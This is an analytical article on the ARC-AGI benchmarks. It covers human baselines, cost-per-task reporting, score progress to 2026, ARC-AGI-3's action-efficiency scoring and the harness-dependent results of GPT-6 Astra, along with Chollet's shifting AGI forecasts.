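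ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on 407 people from varied occupations, who worked alone at computers. It paid each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every task solved. They made 13,405 attempts at test grids and succeeded in 62 percent, spending a median of 2.3 minutes on each. Performance was not clearly related to occupation, programming skill or experience with puzzles. ARC Prize then built the evaluation sets from tasks that at least two people had solved.

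Humans can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-2 as a group, not individually. An average participant scored 60 percent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. Chollet had predicted that a smart person would score over 95 percent without training. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests two reasons for the low average. Some tasks may have more than one legitimate answer, and others may depend on a lucky idea that careful thought doesn't guarantee. The post points out that more than 300 candidate tasks were each solved by fewer than two people. ARC Prize removed those from the evaluation sets, which weakens the point, but a task can still pass the filter when only two of ten people solve it.

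### Why the cost appears beside the score

After o3, ARC Prize acted on Chollet's earlier warning and required every result to include its cost. The June 2025 review called accuracy scores without costs "marketing, not science". ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and calls the relationship a key measure of efficiency.

Dollars are a rough measure, however. On the day of the announcement, the cheaper o3 run on the 400 public tasks was listed at $6,677. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for the same run, only because it applied a different price. The cost per task also leaves out what the developer spent on training. Chollet's formula includes neither money nor computation, so a system can become cheaper to run without learning any more efficiently.

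Costs fell quickly in any case. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93 percent on ARC-AGI-1 for $1.88 per task, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. ARC Prize had paid people more than that per task.

### From 3 percent to 96

In December 2024 Chollet forecast that o3 might score under 30 percent on ARC-AGI-2, even with a large computing budget. The released o3 scored 2.9 percent at the medium setting, and 6.5 percent at high in the June review. He was right to expect a low score and, if anything, overestimated the model. These results are not a strict test of his forecast, though, because it was about the preview version, and the released o3 is a different model that used less computation.

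The older methods did no better. The ARChitects' 2024 system scored 2.5 percent, and the 2020 brute-force winner scored 1.6 percent. *ARC-AGI-2* treats anything below 5 percent as noise.

The table covers the commercial models on ARC Prize's leaderboard. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives the scores and costs for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The November 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists no costs. The company Poetiq supplied a harness, the software around a model that controls its input, memory and access to tools. Poetiq's harness had Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly.

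| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | – |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
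| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | – |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that every type of system lost half to two-thirds of its score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in combining ideas. It attributed the narrower gap in frontier models to heavy spending on computation. The claim of fundamental limitations has not held up well, since GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, less than three points above its score on ARC-AGI-2. Smaller models still show a large gap. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 84.5 percent on the first version and 49.3 percent on the second.

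Scores in the annual contest rose a year later. In 2025 a team called NVARC won with 24.03 percent on the private set, at 20 cents per task. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25 percent, and that four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. According to ARC Prize's leaderboard page, contest entries have a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task.

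In January 2026, Chollet and his colleagues wrote that AI could reach the accuracy target on these puzzles through engineering alone, but that closing the efficiency gap would require fundamental science and new ideas. Less than a year later, four teams met the accuracy target on a small budget. They may have found the new ideas, or fewer may have been needed than Chollet thought. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, both of which Chollet had recommended.

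### Did the laboratories target the test?

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and his colleagues offered another explanation for the rise in scores. They argued that a model can overfit a benchmark without seeing its secret tasks if those tasks resemble the public ones closely enough and the model has trained on plenty of public data. They asserted that this was happening with both grid benchmarks, but said they could not tell whether it was happening "accidentally or intentionally". The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* goes further, arguing that once a target and a large prize exist, "labs will optimize until they hit the number."

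Their main evidence came from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's instructions to the model don't mention ARC or colors, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colors that stand for 3 and 6 in ARC's displays. The model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC in training.

That strongly suggests exposure to ARC, but it is much weaker evidence that the exposure produced the scores. ARC's puzzles and color scheme had been public for years, so a model could learn the color scheme without anyone preparing it for the test. Chollet and his colleagues admitted that they could not measure how much the exposure helped.

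The explanation also creates a problem for Chollet. If practice on public puzzles explains most of a score above 90 percent on hidden ones, the rules of the two sets overlap far more than he intended, and the benchmark was a poor test of fluid intelligence. If practice explains only a little, the models have much of the ability he said they lacked. Patel's old complaint applies here too, since Chollet took low scores as evidence against the models and then found a reason to discount high ones. In his defense, he had allowed for this possibility in 2019, and he responded to the overfitting with a benchmark in a new format.

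### Puzzles without a large model

Some small systems support his view that scale is not the only route. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its answer, scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights and no pretraining. It starts each puzzle from random weights and looks for the puzzle's most compact description. It solved 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1.

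*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system that uses no neural networks. AlexNot searches for the program that describes a puzzle's grids most compactly. It varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones, while pattern-matchers based on core knowledge priors guide the search. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and $0.000035 per task. That is over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC's winning system.

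The score is close to the 12.64 percent that took third place in the 2025 contest, but the contestants faced private tasks, while AlexNot's developers could look at the public ones. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's neural system, the combination scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. This score is not exactly comparable with NVARC's 24.03 percent, because the leaderboard normally shows results on the semi-private set. Case and Danger do not advocate a return to AI without neural networks. Their experiment supports Chollet on efficiency, since a program search with almost no computation solved tasks that the large pretrained models of early 2025 could not. It gives less support to the idea that program search could replace large models, which by late 2026 solved about seven times as many ARC-AGI-2 tasks as AlexNot alone.

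Chollet is pursuing this combination at his research company, Ndea. The company aims to build a system that uses neural networks to guide a search for programs and saves useful pieces of those programs for later problems.

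## What did the 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 show, and how did he move his forecasts?

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each test is a small video game with no instructions. The player has to act to find anything out, including what counts as winning, whereas the earlier grid puzzles came with worked examples that contained everything needed to find the rule.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

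*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test: exploration, modeling, goal-setting and planning. In a hypothetical game, a player might press each key to see what it does (exploration) and work out that one block moves and that red walls stop it (modeling). The player then guesses that the block belongs in a gap on the far side (goal-setting) and finds a route there (planning). If the level doesn't end when the block reaches the gap, the guess was wrong. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

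The designers also tried to prevent the overfitting they suspected on the grid puzzles. They published only 25 games and held back 110, half of them in a semi-private set. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. To check that two games were distinct, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. They considered the games too similar if that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

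Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games applies to people as a group.

### Scoring by actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. Only moves that affect the game count, so a model can reason at any length between them without lowering its score. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 earns 25 percent and one that takes 100 earns 1 percent. ARC Prize caps the ratio at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut cannot inflate the overall score.

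Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A model that completes the first three at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 40 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The number of actions is a proxy for experience in Chollet's definition of intelligence, because a player who needs fewer actions has learned the game from less experience of it. It does not reflect what a model learned in training.

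Critics attacked the scoring as soon as the benchmark came out. The human baseline at launch was the action count of the second-best first-time player, so most of the people tested would have scored below 100 percent. ARC Prize still presented "humans 100%" beside AI scores below 1 percent. The human figure meant that people could finish every game, while the AI figure measured how efficiently a model played. Critics also thought that squaring the ratio of human to AI actions made slow successes look like failures.

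By April, ARC Prize had changed the baseline to the upper median of the players who completed the level, for example the third-best of five. This is fairer, though it still leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize kept the square in the scoring formula, arguing that without it, a model needing twice as many actions as a person would still earn half marks, making near-human play harder to distinguish from much worse play.

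The squared penalty cannot explain most of the early gap. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4 percent. Scores under 1 percent therefore mean models mostly failed to finish levels within the limit. The limit could still exclude some slow successes, since the model in the 100-action example would be cut off and earn nothing.

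### From under 1 percent to 99.9

In September 2026, about six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. The table compares it with earlier models. The scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, come from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

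| Model | Standard harness or similar | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (at launch) | 0.1% | – |
| GPT-5.4 (at launch) | 0.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (at launch) | 0.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The results don't include some strong competitors. Willison noted in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published result on the benchmark at the time.

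With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Astra therefore beat the benchmark by the standard *ARC-AGI-3* had set, which was to match human action efficiency on games the AI had not seen before.

Frontier models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, use about as many actions as people do. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had instead expected an AI able to finish a game to need many more actions than a person, because it would explore more. Brute-force methods do need many more actions.

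The comparison favors Astra in one respect. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can work through many possible moves before making one. ARC Prize paid its human players for finishing games, not for using fewer moves, and pressing a key to see what happens is often easier than working it out. People might have used fewer moves than the baseline if they had tried to.

Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but it used far more money and energy. Its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, and pointed out that most of this fee pays for a person's time. At electricity prices, the energy a player's brain uses on a game costs less than a tenth of a cent.

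### The model or the software around it?

The two scores differ because the two setups gave Astra different information from earlier turns. A game takes many turns, and the harness makes a new request to the model at each one. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible reply, so any reasoning left out of those notes is lost. The provider adapter uses features that OpenAI built for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when a game runs long.

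With the adapter, Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens than with the standard harness and took less than a third of the time, counting only the combinations of game and reasoning setting it solved with both. That fits the idea that Astra spent much of its effort under the standard harness repeating reasoning it had already done.

TNW argued that the 99.9 percent score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI was selling a model. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with reasoning set to "none", far above the 62.7 percent it reached in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum. Oddly, Astra also scored higher in the standard harness with reasoning set to "none" (35.2 percent) than with it set to "low" (17.5 percent). Perhaps a model that cannot reason in hidden text reasons in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

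In April, ARC Prize reported that a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another. The Duke team had built the harness while looking at three other public games. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses carry their designers' knowledge of particular games, and planned to use none for official scores. The 97.1 percent score also showed that the model could read the screen well enough to play at least some games, which weakens the objection about perception that critics had raised against the grid puzzles.

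The provider adapter uses documented features that amount to memory and that any developer can call. It contains no strategies of that kind. Human players also remember what they were thinking on the previous turn, so the adapter arguably brings the test closer to human conditions. ARC Prize nevertheless maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It now publishes both scores, labeled separately.

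The score depended on the model as well as the software. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. With the adapter, Sol would score about 30 percent, according to an OpenAI estimate quoted by intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. Better memory helped both models, but Astra is well ahead of Sol with or without it.

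Other models may also have been more capable than their standard scores suggested. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 percent to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

### Notes in symbols

The standard harness saves only written notes, so ARC Prize could see how Astra kept track of a game. ARC Prize found that Astra had turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules. In one game, where the player changes the lengths of colored mechanisms, Astra's plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", with 8 and 10 standing for colors. Astra recorded each control as the coordinates of the cell to click, such as "rotate=(49,18)" for turning something. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but less precisely.

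ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs for combat and the guards' patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined work of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help.

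Astra inferred explicit rules from a few observations and used them to plan, and in PRO-LONG it wrote the rules as programs. This is close to the program synthesis that Chollet had recommended.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product now did so. He said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, which he considered the key question. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

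Believers in scaling can instead argue from the same notes that developers may not have to build in symbolic methods if a large neural network learns to invent notation when it needs some. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no engineer gave Astra a separate component for symbolic reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behavior) and alignment.

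So the notes support Chollet on what a capable system does, but count against the view that people must design it to do so. They don't show how much the symbols mattered, because ARC Prize did not test Astra without the notation. In the runs with the best scores, the model also kept reasoning that ARC Prize could not see, which may have taken any form.

Astra's results may not come from scaling alone, though. *Astra* (2026), a post by the blogger Manton Reece, says the news site The Information reported shortly before the release that the model uses a looped transformer. Such a network passes information through the same block of layers several times, so it can do more computation without writing out more reasoning. If the report is right, a change in architecture may explain some of Astra's performance. Marcus complained that outsiders knew too little about the system to judge what it could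 do.

### The forecasts

Chollet had been moving his AGI forecast before Astra appeared. In 2025 he shortened it to about five years. In March 2026 he said "early 2030s", which is about the same date or slightly later.

In February 2026, Chollet also wrote that he expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", according to a post quoted in the Hacker News discussion. Frontier models did very poorly at the time with a minimal harness, but he warned that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted the benchmark as they had ARC-AGI-2. After Astra's release, he wrote that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise many people.

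He then also moved his AGI forecast earlier. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of a report by The Decoder, describes the change but gives no new date.

Chollet's forecast for the benchmark was wrong, but six months instead of twelve is a modest error for a forecast of this kind. One commenter on Hacker News objected to treating an offhand estimate as a measure of how fast AI is progressing. Chollet also counted the benchmark as saturated based on the adapter score. With the minimal kind of harness he had mentioned in February, Astra still scored 62.7 percent.

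His condition about targeting makes the error harder to interpret. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, the fast rise would be weaker evidence of general ability, and he would have had less reason to move his date for AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this kind of preparation, but ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI did this. Chollet had partly attributed high scores on the grid puzzles to such training, but he treated the new result as evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had thought.

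### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

Others went further than Chollet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but declined to call it AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that saturating the benchmark would not prove that AGI had arrived. The games have a narrow format with fixed rules and goals, while real-world problems are often open-ended.

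ARC Prize had set this condition beforehand. The condition meant that even a perfect score could not have settled the question in AI's favor, although a low score counted as evidence of a gap between AI and people.

For the next generation of benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses those improvements to make more. These tests would differ in kind from the first three. They fit poorly with Chollet's 2024 criterion for AGI, which was about tasks that ordinary people find easy, because ordinary people find it hard to make original discoveries or design better AI systems.
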